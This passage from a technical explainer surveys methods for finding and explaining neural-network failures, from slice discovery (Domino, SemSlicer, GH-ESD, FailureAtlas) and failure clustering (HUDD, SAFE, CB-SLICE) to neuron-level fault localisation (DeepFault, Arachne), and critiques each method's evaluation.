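| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. Domino, PlaneSpot and random errors stayed in the same order when the researchers changed the 20-point threshold. Participants found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but half of the resulting hypotheses for PlaneSpot were wrong.

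A slice's coherence did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. PlaneSpot and Domino slices had almost the same number of matching images, yet their success rates differed by 24 points. The rank correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06 across the two algorithms, indistinguishable from zero. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60 per cent of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent overall.

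People also interpreted the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the algorithms' slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30 per cent of the slices, they gave three different descriptions.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. An accuracy measured on 15 images can have a standard error of 13 points, so some hypotheses near the 20-point threshold may be on the wrong side of it. The researchers also drew their check images from the pool that the algorithms had searched, so some may have come from the original slice, which would make a hypothesis look better than it was. The 44 excluded hypotheses probably include many about rare conditions, which are a major reason for using slice discovery.

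### Why a slice looks worse than the whole group

Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherent slices mislead people because the algorithms select for errors, so a slice may contain most of a group's failures and few of its successes. They did not test this explanation directly, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the invented test set wear hats, and hats have no effect on the detector. It misses 42 of these people, or 4.2 per cent, the same as its overall miss rate. A slice discovery algorithm might group 15 of those misses with 5 successful detections of people in hats. An engineer looking at the slice would then see 20 people with hats and a miss rate of 75 per cent. The description "people wearing hats" fits every image in the slice, but it misidentifies where the detector fails, because the slice omits 953 of the 958 people with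 hats that the detector found.

The remedy is to collect new examples that match the description, without first checking whether the model fails on them, and then compare their failure rate with the overall rate. For hats, 20 new images should contain about one miss instead of 15. Johnson and colleagues also recommend that tools show users counter-evidence, such as matching images that the model handles correctly. Existing tools tend to retrieve more examples like those that suggested the hypothesis, which can reinforce a mistaken belief.

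Fresh examples can show that the model does badly on a group, but the group may have several properties in common, which leaves the cause unclear. Olesen and colleagues faced this problem when they studied classifiers that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Earlier research had found an unexplained performance gap between men and women. From their slices and earlier work on such classifiers, they hypothesized that the network was relying on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The network was more confident when a drain was visible, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

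In the two datasets they used, drains were more common in some groups of male patients than in the corresponding groups of female patients. The researchers therefore compared the sexes on two test sets, one with the natural distribution of drains and one with drains equally common in men and women. The performance gap was significant on the natural test set (p < 0.001) but not on the balanced one (p > 0.1). This comparison is much stronger evidence than the slices alone, although a non-significant result does not prove that the gap is zero, and the slices also differed in which other diseases the patients had.

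For partial lung collapse, the researchers noticed that the presence of heart-monitor cables seemed to differ between the best and worst slices. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95 per cent of the images sampled from the worst slice and 10 per cent of those from the best. The researchers report no balanced comparison for cables, and they sampled from the same slices that had suggested the hypothesis, so it is less well supported than the one about drains.

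### Starting from a description

Some later methods reverse the order. They start with a description, find all the inputs that match it, and then measure how well the model performs on them. SemSlicer, a text-labelling method by Yang and colleagues, works this way. They present it as a complement to slice discovery and cite Johnson's finding that a model may do badly on the discovered slice but not on the complete group.

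SemSlicer turns the user's criterion into a yes-or-no question about each text. In the best fully automatic version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight examples, and a smaller language model uses those examples as a guide to label the whole dataset. Labeling 6,000 comments this way costs about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members people had already labelled. They measured F1, which combines the share of selected texts that belong to the slice with the share of the slice that SemSlicer finds. The average F1 was 71.6 per cent for the automatic version and 75.9 per cent when a person helped write the question. Some apparent mistakes were gaps in the human labels: the researchers inspected 40 texts that SemSlicer had supposedly included by mistake and judged that 24 did belong.

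These imperfect slices were good enough to detect weaknesses. Performance was significantly worse on seven of the 26 slices than on their dataset as a whole, and the automatic version found all seven, with one false alarm. But it can understate a weakness, because texts that don't belong dilute the slice. In one dataset, a classifier of toxic comments was 75 per cent accurate on comments that mentioned Black people, but 79 per cent accurate on SemSlicer's version of that slice.

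*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of criteria, for programs that locate objects in images. A language model receives a description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause failures, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A model that handles both images and text describes regions of sample images, and the language model proposes further conditions based on features that recur in these descriptions.

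The image-and-text model then judges how well each object matches each hypothesis. It considers both correct detections and errors, so the selection does not depend on failure. The matching score compares the model's internal scores z for answering "yes" and "no":

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score c increases. To test this, GH-ESD takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c and moves a window along the list. In each window, it fits a straight line relating the error to c. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. In the published examples, it accepted rubbish containers that look like trucks as a cause of errors, but not very distant cars, for which the errors showed no consistent trend.

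To evaluate GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues created a dataset of more than 12,000 images. Three computer vision researchers examined the errors of several models and defined 42 types of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On the object-detection part, 73 per cent of the ten best matches for each slice were correct, compared with 63 per cent for HiBug2, a method that searches combinations of tags. Of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses, 74 per cent corresponded to a known type of failure, compared with 36 per cent of HiBug2's 3,666 combinations. The language model that had written GH-ESD's hypotheses also judged these correspondences.

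The evaluation probably underestimates false alarms because the researchers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for objects outside the defined slices. This removed stray errors that could create misleading trends. Choosing the steepest of many slopes also favours chance patterns, especially since a window may contain as few as five objects. An alternative test based on rank correlation partly addresses this concern. It performed about as well (an F1 of 0.78 against 0.77), and its results remained stable after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

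A repair experiment gives more practical evidence. GH-ESD had identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a weakness. Training a detector further on all images with bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, while giving extra weight to images that matched this hypothesis raised it to 33.6. The experiment covers only one object and one hypothesis, but it shows that the description was useful for the repair.

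### Choosing what to label or generate next

Labelling every input by hand takes a lot of work, and clustering without labels is unreliable. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) propose that a person label a limited number of examples chosen by a program. The program starts with a few examples whose slice membership is known and trains a small classifier to recognise other members. It then selects another example for the person to label, adds the answer to its training data and repeats the process until it reaches the labelling limit. The most effective strategies selected examples for which the classifier's predictions were least certain.

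The experiments used online comments and activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. One slice contained comments that readers had reacted to with "disagree". The best classifier recognised members of this slice with 85.8 per cent accuracy, using 250 of 12,504 possible labels. A simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81 per cent with the raw activations. It reached 83 per cent with 1,000 labels when its input came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features.

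Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than slices defined by readers' reactions, probably because they contain more distinctive words. Because all the slices were defined before the experiment began, the results show that a program can learn from few labels which comments belong to a known group, but not that it can discover an unknown group. The 85.8 per cent figure is the best test result from several configurations, so it is probably somewhat too high.

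With models that generate images, researchers can create new test cases instead of searching an existing collection. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build prompts from 758 things and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. Their program, FailureAtlas, first tests each thing alone ("a dog"), then adds one attribute ("a jumping dog") and then another. For every prompt, it generates 25 images and asks a separate model multiple-choice questions about what they show. A prompt counts as a failure if fewer than 80 per cent of the answers match the prompt.

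This search would cover about 7.4 million prompts, so FailureAtlas takes two shortcuts. First, if a prompt fails, the program skips all longer versions of it, assuming that extra attributes usually make the task harder. This also keeps the reported failures as simple as possible. Second, a small network trained on earlier results predicts which prompts will fail, and the program tests those first. This second shortcut roughly doubled the speed at which the program found failures.

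FailureAtlas found 247,430 failing prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, and 439,942 for the more capable SDXL Turbo. SDXL Turbo has more because it passed more of the simple prompts, so the program tested more of their longer versions. The models are easier to compare on things without attributes, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of 758 and SDXL Turbo failed on 91.

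Because FailureAtlas writes the description first and generates new images from it, its slices do not have the selection problem that Johnson and colleagues identified. Their accuracy depends instead on the model that judges the images. That model agreed with people on 96 per cent of things but only about 85 per cent of attributes, so its errors could move a prompt across the 80 per cent threshold. Each prompt's success rate is also uncertain because it is measured over only 25 images. If the true rate is 80 per cent, the standard error is 8 points, so many prompts near the threshold could change category in a second run.

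## Do failures with the same cause look alike inside the network?

A network can fail on two images for the same reason even if they look different. A detector might miss one pedestrian at a bus stop and another beside a hedge because its output depended mostly on the background rather than the person both times. The pixels have little in common, but the intermediate outputs that led to the misses may be similar. Several methods use this idea to group failures, so engineers can look for the cause of each group instead of examining every image.

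*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a version called HUDD (heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of DNNs), which the team developed with IEE, a supplier of sensors for car interiors. Many units are active for an image without affecting the answer, so HUDD compares failures by how much each unit contributed to the wrong output.

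### Tracing an output back through the layers

HUDD calculates these contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network processes the image as usual while the program stores every activation. The program then takes the score of the class that the network chose and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, dividing it among the units that produced it. In a layer of weighted sums, unit i receives this much relevance from the units j in the layer above:

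Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · max(0, wᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance that unit j has already received. The fraction is unit i's share of everything that raised unit j's activation. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 6, and three units feed into it with activations of 2, 1 and 3 through weights of 1, 2 and −1. Their contributions z are 2, 2 and 0, with the third set to 0 because its weight is negative, so the units receive relevances of 3, 3 and 0.

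This version of the rule counts only positive weights, so the unit with the negative weight receives nothing, even though it is the most active. The result shows what supported the wrong answer but not what counted against it. For example, if a dark coat suppresses a unit that would otherwise have responded to a person, the result does not show the suppression directly.

### How HUDD forms its clusters

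The relevances of all the units in one layer make up a heatmap. HUDD computes a heatmap for every failing test image at every layer. Five of the six networks in the evaluation were modelled on the image classifier AlexNet, in which one layer gives 43,264 values per image and another gives 4,096. HUDD rescales each layer's values to run from 0 to 1, then measures the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared differences between their heatmaps.

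Hierarchical clustering turns these distances into groups. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. This produces a tree that the program can cut at any level. HUDD cuts it where adding more clusters would hardly make the groups tighter.

HUDD repeats the clustering for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. It measures tightness by the average distance between images in the same cluster, weighted by cluster size and divided by the number of clusters. The choice may therefore depend partly on the size of the layer and the number of clusters. If individual values varied equally from image to image in two layers, distances in the layer with 43,264 values would be about three times as large as in the one with 4,096, so the smaller layer would look tighter. Dividing by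 the number of clusters also favours layers that split into many groups.

An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and works out what they share. One of IEE's networks sorts photographs of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions, such as top left. In one cluster the pupil was barely visible, and in another the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. A third cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, which is not one of the eight directions. HUDD grouped these eyes together even though the network had given them several different wrong labels. More training images would not help with these errors, because the list of classes is missing one.

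For faults that retraining can fix, engineers collect new images without labelling them. HUDD assigns each new image to the cluster that contains the most similar failing image, and sets a quota for each cluster:

quota = (test images × 0.3) × (1 − accuracy) × (cluster's share of the failures)

In the invented test set of 10,000 pedestrians and 420 misses, the quotas would add up to 126 images, and a cluster with 100 of the misses would get 30. The engineers label only the selected images. HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, which keeps common causes from crowding out rare ones. It then adds all the images to the original training set and continues training from the existing weights.

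### What the evaluation of HUDD found

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. It grouped the failing images into 14 to 20 clusters for five of the networks and 71 for the sixth, which locates points on a face. Looking at five images per cluster would mean inspecting between 1.5 and 23 per cent of the failing images.

To check whether the clusters corresponded to causes, Fahmy and colleagues used images from simulators, which record the settings used to generate each image. They listed in advance the values of these settings that were likely to cause failures, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two directions. They counted a cluster as a success if one of the listed settings had at least 50 per cent less variance within the cluster than among all failures and its average was close to a value on the list.

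For gaze detection, 13 of 15 clusters met this standard, though the paper elsewhere lists 16 clusters for the same network. So did 15 of 17 clusters for a network that recognises head poses and 8 of 14 for one that detects closed eyes. The other two head-pose clusters showed faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. Teeth are a plausible cause, but HUDD clusters only failures, so the clusters do not show how often the network succeeds on such faces.

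The gaze result is also easier to achieve than it sounds. An angle counted as "close" to a boundary if it was within a quarter of the 45-degree range that each direction covers, so half of all possible angles qualify. The proportion is much higher among the failing images, where the counts for each boundary in a later study of the same network by Attaoui and colleagues add up to 4,766 of 5,371, or 89 per cent. Any method that grouped similar gaze angles would therefore produce many clusters near a boundary, whether or not it used heatmaps.

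The retraining experiments do include a comparison with random selection. The researchers labelled the same number of new images, chosen at random, and retrained the network on either all of them or only those it got wrong. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives test-set accuracy in per cent, and each row includes the better of the two random methods.

| Network's task | Before retraining | Random selection | HUDD | HUDD's advantage (points) |
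|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 0.43 |
| Closed eyes | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07 | 66.73 | 68.13 | 1.40 |
| Points on the face | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 0.37 |

HUDD did better than random selection every time, but most of the improvement came from having more images. Retraining raised the face network's accuracy by about 30 points with images chosen by HUDD and by about 29 with images chosen at random. The test also somewhat favours HUDD, because HUDD chose images that resembled failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same set.

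### Clustering without the failing network

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which companies that buy finished networks may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) adds that engineers must write a relevance rule for each type of layer and that comparing thousands of units for hundreds of images is slow. Attaoui and colleagues also suspect that the distances are noisy. If only a few units matter to a failure, many tiny differences in the other units can add up and obscure the differences in those few.

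Their alternative, SAFE, describes each failing image using the intermediate outputs of VGG-16, a network trained to classify everyday photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. SAFE uses nothing from the failing network itself. It compresses each description to 100 numbers and clusters the results with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions of any shape and leaves out isolated images. The researchers report better results overall than with HUDD, including accuracy gains of up to 35 per cent after retraining.

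In both methods, a person still has to say what the images in a cluster have in common. The same research group developed SEDE to automate this step. SEDE uses a simulator to describe a cluster as ranges of parameters, such as a head turned more than 40 degrees in dim light (the figure is invented). A range is easier to check on new images than an impression from five pictures. But the ranges can only cover parameters the simulator controls. For example, some of HUDD's clusters for closed eyes showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, and the simulator had no setting for eye shape.

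### The comparison of 99 pipelines

HUDD and SAFE differ in the features they use, how they compress them and how they cluster them, so comparing the two directly cannot show which difference matters. Attaoui and colleagues therefore tested 99 pipelines, combining each of 11 sources of features with three options for compression and three clustering algorithms. Eight of the sources came from four ImageNet networks, each used with and without further training on the task's own images. The other three were an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images), HUDD's heatmaps and heatmaps of the input pixels.

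Because nobody knows the true causes of most failures, the researchers created failures with known causes. They took images that a network had classified correctly, made changes such as adding blur, noise, darkness or a face mask, and kept the cases that then failed. They judged the pipelines by purity and coverage. Purity is the largest share of a cluster's images that comes from a single cause. Coverage is the percentage of causes that account for at least 90 per cent of the images in at least one cluster.

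Features from networks trained on ImageNet, with no further training, gave a median purity of 80 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the group that contained the autoencoder and both kinds of heatmap. The researchers recommend a pipeline that combines VGG-16, a compression method called UMAP, and DBSCAN. It reached 94.3 per cent purity and 96.7 per cent coverage across six networks.

This does not settle whether the failing network's internals are useful, because 24 of the 29 combinations of network and cause in the experiment involve blur, noise, darkness or a change of scale. These affect the whole picture, and any competent vision network can distinguish a blurred image from a dark one. The researchers explain that heatmaps are less suited to the task because they show which parts of the image influenced the output. Two blurred faces can have quite different heatmaps if one has a shadow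 on the mouth and the other on the eyes.

The researchers also ran the pipelines on failures that had occurred without any alteration. They could do this for three networks (gaze, closed eyes and head pose), where they treated simulator settings near troublesome values as the presumed causes. The table gives the results, in per cent, for four pipelines on these networks, all using DBSCAN.

| Features | Compression | Purity, created failures | Coverage, created failures | Purity, natural failures | Coverage, natural failures |
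|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD's heatmaps | PCA | 55 | 25 | 85 | 86 |
| HUDD's heatmaps | UMAP | 99 | 96 | 92 | 91 |
| VGG-16 | None | 78 | 58 | 87 | 62 |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | 100 | 100 | 87 | 100 |

PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while UMAP is designed to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours. Replacing PCA with UMAP raised the purity of HUDD's clusters from 55 to 99 per cent on the created failures. This difference is much larger than the difference between heatmaps and VGG-16 when both use UMAP. The original HUDD is not among the 99 pipelines because the researchers dropped hierarchical clustering after a preliminary test. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against some clustering choices than against heatmaps.

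On natural failures, heatmaps with UMAP had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines, while VGG-16 with UMAP had the best coverage. The advantage in purity is small, and there is little evidence for it. In the network for closed eyes, 279 of the 283 failing images shared one presumed cause, so almost any grouping would look pure.

No pipeline did well on causes that accounted for less than 5 per cent of the failures. The recommended pipeline covered all the common created causes but only 85 per cent of the less common ones. It also split each cause into about six clusters on average, so an engineer has to recognise that several clusters show the same problem. Pipelines with K-means, which divides the data into a set number of compact groups, produced far fewer clusters but missed many causes.

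An engineer who wants to know which visible conditions accompany failure can therefore usually do without the network's internals. In Domino's tests, too, CLIP embeddings worked better than the classifier's own activations for finding most kinds of weak slice. But external features cannot show what the failing network computed. If a detector fails on two similar night images, one because it finds no outline and the other because it mistakes the outline for a tree, VGG-16 will group them together. Heatmaps might separate them but would not describe either cause in words.

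### Networks that predict concepts on the way

A concept bottleneck model has named intermediate outputs. Its concept encoder estimates the probability that an image contains each concept on a fixed list, such as "black bill" or "forest". Its label predictor then predicts the class from these concepts alone. People can overwrite a concept and observe how the output changes. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to group a network's errors and describe each group.

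CB-SLICE begins by looking for influential concepts. For each misclassified image, it sets concept i to absent and then to present, and measures how far the output probabilities ŷ move:

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the probability the encoder assigned to the concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For each true class, CB-SLICE averages each concept's scores over the errors and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

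Suppose a network gives "legs visible" a probability of 0.4, treats it as absent, and predicts a pedestrian with probability 0.2. Setting the concept to present raises the pedestrian probability to 0.7. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.58, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives a score of 0.23. The other term is zero because the label predictor in these experiments receives each concept as a yes or no, so setting a concept to absent changes nothing when it is already treated as absent. If the encoder had given "legs visible" a probability of only 0.01, the same change in output would score 0.006. A confident mistake about a concept therefore scores low on that image, even if correcting it would correct the output.

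CB-SLICE then clusters the errors by the encoder's raw scores for the selected concepts. Like Domino, it uses a mixture of normal distributions, with extra terms that favour groups whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. To describe a group, it changes each concept again and measures how far this shifts an image's probability of belonging to the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords. These keywords explain why the image belongs to the group, which may not be why the network chose the wrong class.

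Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weak groups. In one of them, Waterbirds, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so classifiers tend to fail on the exceptions. The scores are the precision, in per cent, among a slice's ten most typical images. Both methods ran on concept models whose two parts were trained together.

| Dataset | Domino | CB-SLICE |
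|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62 | 83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 64 | 84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 86 | 91 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two handwritten digits) | 41 | 100 |

Some of this advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors, as the researchers suggest. The two weak groups in Waterbirds make up 5 per cent of the validation images but, judging by the reported accuracies, about half of the errors. A method that starts from the errors therefore has far fewer other images to separate from these groups.

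The keywords can be more specific than a description of the scene. In one Waterbirds slice, the network mistook land birds for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size", a concept that belongs to water birds in about 94 per cent of cases. "Water in the background" would explain these errors less well, because the network classified about 80 per cent of land birds on water correctly.

### The costs of a concept model

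CB-SLICE requires a label for every concept in every training image. The researchers used 112 concepts for the birds' appearance and four for the background, and used CLIP to generate the concept labels for cats and dogs. If the concept list omits the property that causes the failures, the keywords can't include it.

It also requires a concept model, which may fail differently from the network that engineers want to understand. The researchers trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows validation accuracy in per cent on some of the groups where models tend to fail.

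| Group | Ordinary network | Concept model, parts trained in sequence | Concept model, parts trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 75.0 | 47.7 | 63.6 |
| Land birds on water | 83.2 | 81.9 | 80.6 |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0 | 48.0 | 42.0 |
| Men with blond hair | 95.6 | 76.9 | 69.8 |

Several of these groups contain only about 50 images, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the concept models do worse in every row. Some of the failures CB-SLICE explains may therefore not exist in the ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues note that engineers can build a concept model on top of an existing network, which might narrow the gap, but they did not test CB-SLICE that way.

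### Must the error begin in a concept?

CB-SLICE rests on the claim that, when the output depends on predicted concepts, "systematic errors must originate from these concept predictions". This does not follow, because the output also depends on the label predictor, which can turn correct concepts into a wrong answer. The concept list may also leave out information the task needs, and then even a perfect encoder and a well-trained label predictor would make mistakes.

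Some of the paper's own results contradict the premise. In MNIST-Sum, the researchers had made the pair (2, 2) rare in training. CB-SLICE found a slice in which the network correctly recognised both 2s but gave their sum as 5. Konforti and colleagues attribute this to the label predictor, which was trained on too few examples of the pair, and they treat such slices as a useful sign of rare combinations. In another slice, which does fit the premise, the encoder misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2, and the network output 5 instead of 6.

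One slice needs more examples of the pair (2, 2), and the other needs more varied examples of the digit 3. Engineers can tell such cases apart by giving the label predictor the true concepts. If the answer becomes correct, the encoder caused the error. If it stays wrong, the predictor or the list of concepts is at fault. This test doesn't work with relevance heatmaps, because nobody knows the correct value of an unnamed unit.

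## Can particular neurons or weights be blamed?

Similar activations can show which failures belong together, but an engineer repairing a trained network still has to choose which weights to change. Several methods try to narrow the choice by ranking neurons (the network's units) or individual weights by how strongly they are associated with failure. The simplest scores used for this ranking come from debugging ordinary programs.

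### Counting what runs in failed tests

Spectrum-based fault localisation ranks the lines of a program by comparing failed tests with passed ones. A tool records which lines run in each test and then makes four counts for every line:

- af, the failed tests in which the line ran
- ap, the passed tests in which it ran
- nf, the failed tests in which it did not run
- np, the passed tests in which it did not run

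A formula turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. Three well-known ones are:

Tarantula = [af / (af + nf)] / [af / (af + nf) + ap / (ap + np)]

Ochiai = af / √((af + nf) · (af + ap))

D* = af³ / (ap + nf)

Tarantula compares the share of failed tests that run a line of code with the share of passed tests that do, and gives 0.5 when the shares are equal. Ochiai multiplies the share of failures in which the line ran by the share of the line's runs that ended in failure, then takes the square root. D* has no upper limit and uses an adjustable exponent, commonly set to 3.

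Suppose three of ten tests fail, and one line runs in all three failing tests and one passing test. That line scores 0.88 on Tarantula, 0.87 on Ochiai and 27 on D*. A line that runs in all ten tests scores 0.5, 0.55 and 3.9. The programmer reads the lines from the highest score down until they find a faulty one. The score only suggests where to look first, and the evidence that a line is faulty comes from reading it.

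The method is useless on a network's own code, because the same lines run for every image and every line would get a Tarantula score of 0.5. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies the method to neurons instead. It treats a neuron as having "run" when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, and makes the same four counts for every neuron between the input and output layers.

### Three neurons in the pedestrian detector

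In the invented test set, the detector failed on 420 images and passed on 9,580. The table gives made-up counts for three of its neurons.

| Neuron | Active on failed images | Active on passed images | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 600 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 37,500 |
| B | 42 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 191 |
| C | 352 | 2,848 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 14,957 |

Neuron A is active in 71 per cent of the detector's failures, but also in many of its successes. Neuron B is active almost only when the detector fails, but in just a tenth of the failures. Tarantula ranks B above A, while Ochiai does the reverse. Both rankings are reasonable, but an engineer would inspect a different neuron first depending on which one they used.

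Neuron C is more troubling because it has a higher Ochiai score than B even though nothing is wrong with it. It is active on exactly the 3,200 images with small pedestrians, so it detects small pedestrians perfectly. The detector misses 11 per cent of them, which is enough to produce C's higher score. Later layers may even need C's signal to find the small pedestrians that the detector does find, and if so, suppressing C would cause more misses. The same confounding made night look harmful, but here the third factor is behind a neuron instead of a recorded attribute. A programmer can read a suspected line of code and see that it is correct, but an engineer has no comparable way to read a neuron.

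A line of code either runs or does not, but an activation is a number, so the analyst must also choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active. Moving that threshold changes all four counts. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) criticises DeepFault for relying on an arbitrary threshold.

### What DeepFault's experiment measured

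Eniser and colleagues tested DeepFault on six small networks. Three classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 95 to 96.6 per cent accuracy, and three classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, with 70.1 to 76.1 per cent. The researchers made the counts separately for each class and selected the highest-scoring neurons.

They then took test images that the network had classified correctly and altered the pixels to increase the activations of the selected neurons. For each pixel, the program calculated how a change would affect each selected neuron, averaged these effects and moved the pixel in the average direction, by at most 10 per cent of its range. The researchers reasoned that the altered images should cause errors if the selected neurons are important to the network's errors. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy on the altered images when they selected ten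 neurons.

| Network | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 30 neurons | 23 | 20 | 23 | 75 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 25 | 40 | 23 | 26 | 86 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 20 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 128 | 20 | 16 | 90 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 256 | 47 | 47 | 100 | 84 |

On the digit networks, all three scores found neurons that caused many more errors than random ones. On CIFAR-10, D* did no better than random selection, and for the two networks in the table its images caused fewer errors than those from random selection. Eniser and colleagues attribute this to D* choosing neurons in early layers, which have less influence on the final decision. Ochiai did only slightly better than random selection on the third CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy was 88 per cent with its ten neurons and 91 per cent with random ones.

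The random results suggest that the test measures something besides suspiciousness. Accuracy on the digit networks fell to between 39 and 59 per cent with one random neuron, but only to between 75 and 87 per cent with ten. This is probably because ten unrelated neurons lead to different changes to each pixel, which partly cancel when the program averages them. Neurons that are active on the same failed images tend to respond to similar things, so their changes add up. Part of the gap between suspicious and random neurons may therefore come from how similar the selected neurons are to each other.

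Eniser and colleagues conclude that the weights of the suspicious neurons are insufficiently trained. The experiment does not support this, because a healthy neuron can produce the same result. Suppose a network classifies some handwritten 1s as 7s. A neuron that correctly responds to the horizontal bar of a 7 will be active on many of those 1s, so it will score highly for that class. If the program alters a clear 1 until this neuron is active, the image will contain traces of a bar, and the network may well classify it as a 7 even though the neuron is working correctly.

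Inducing errors through a neuron shows that it influences the network's answers, but not that it is defective. A more relevant test would be to reduce the neuron's activation on images the network got wrong without manipulation and check whether the answers become correct. DeepFault also changes only the images, not the weights, so it provides no evidence that adjusting the neuron's weights would fix any errors.

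### Paths instead of single neurons

Hashemifar and colleagues argue that scoring neurons one at a time does not account for how an error travels through the network. A neuron in the third layer may look suspicious only because a neuron in the second layer passes it a faulty value. Their method, NP-SBFL, instead scores chains of neurons across successive layers.

It finds the chains with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that HUDD uses for its heatmaps, and keeps the most relevant neurons in each layer. The version used here counts negative as well as positive weights. It then scores the resulting paths with Tarantula, Ochiai and Barinel. To test a path, the program alters an image in stages, activating the first neuron, then the next while keeping the first active, and so on.

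The paper reports a "fault detection rate" of 96.75 per cent for the best version of NP-SBFL and 89.90 per cent for DeepFault. When the researchers kept the path analysis but replaced the staged gradient ascent with ordinary gradient ascent, the best rate was 60.61 per cent. The rate therefore depends more on how the program alters the images than on whether the method analyses paths or neurons, so it is a poor guide to how accurately either method locates a fault.

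Paths address a weakness of single-neuron scores by keeping together neurons that act together. But they have the same problem as neuron C, because the path that carries "small pedestrian" from the first layer to the last would also be active on most of the misses. Hashemifar and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, because nobody expects a trained network to be right every time.

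### Choosing weights by gradient and impact

Repairing the selected part is a stronger test of blame than provoking errors through it. In *Arachne*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) select individual weights, then search for new values that correct the failures. They consider only the weights leading into the output layer because they assume that changing earlier layers would disturb more of the network's behaviour.

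Arachne calculates two numbers for each weight. One is the gradient of the loss on the failing input, the same quantity that training uses. The other is the forward impact, which measures how much the weight contributed to the output. For a weight w from unit i to output unit j, with activations oᵢ and oⱼ, they are:

gradient = ∂L/∂oⱼ · ∂oⱼ/∂w

forward impact = oᵢ · w

The program first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for every failing input. From these it selects the Pareto front, the weights that no other weight beats on both measures. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, and four units send their activations to the "pedestrian" output. For this image, the size of each weight's gradient is 0.8 times the activation of its unit.

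| Sending unit | Activation | Weight | Size of gradient | Forward impact | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Q | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Yes |
| R | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No, Q is higher on both |
| S | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Yes |

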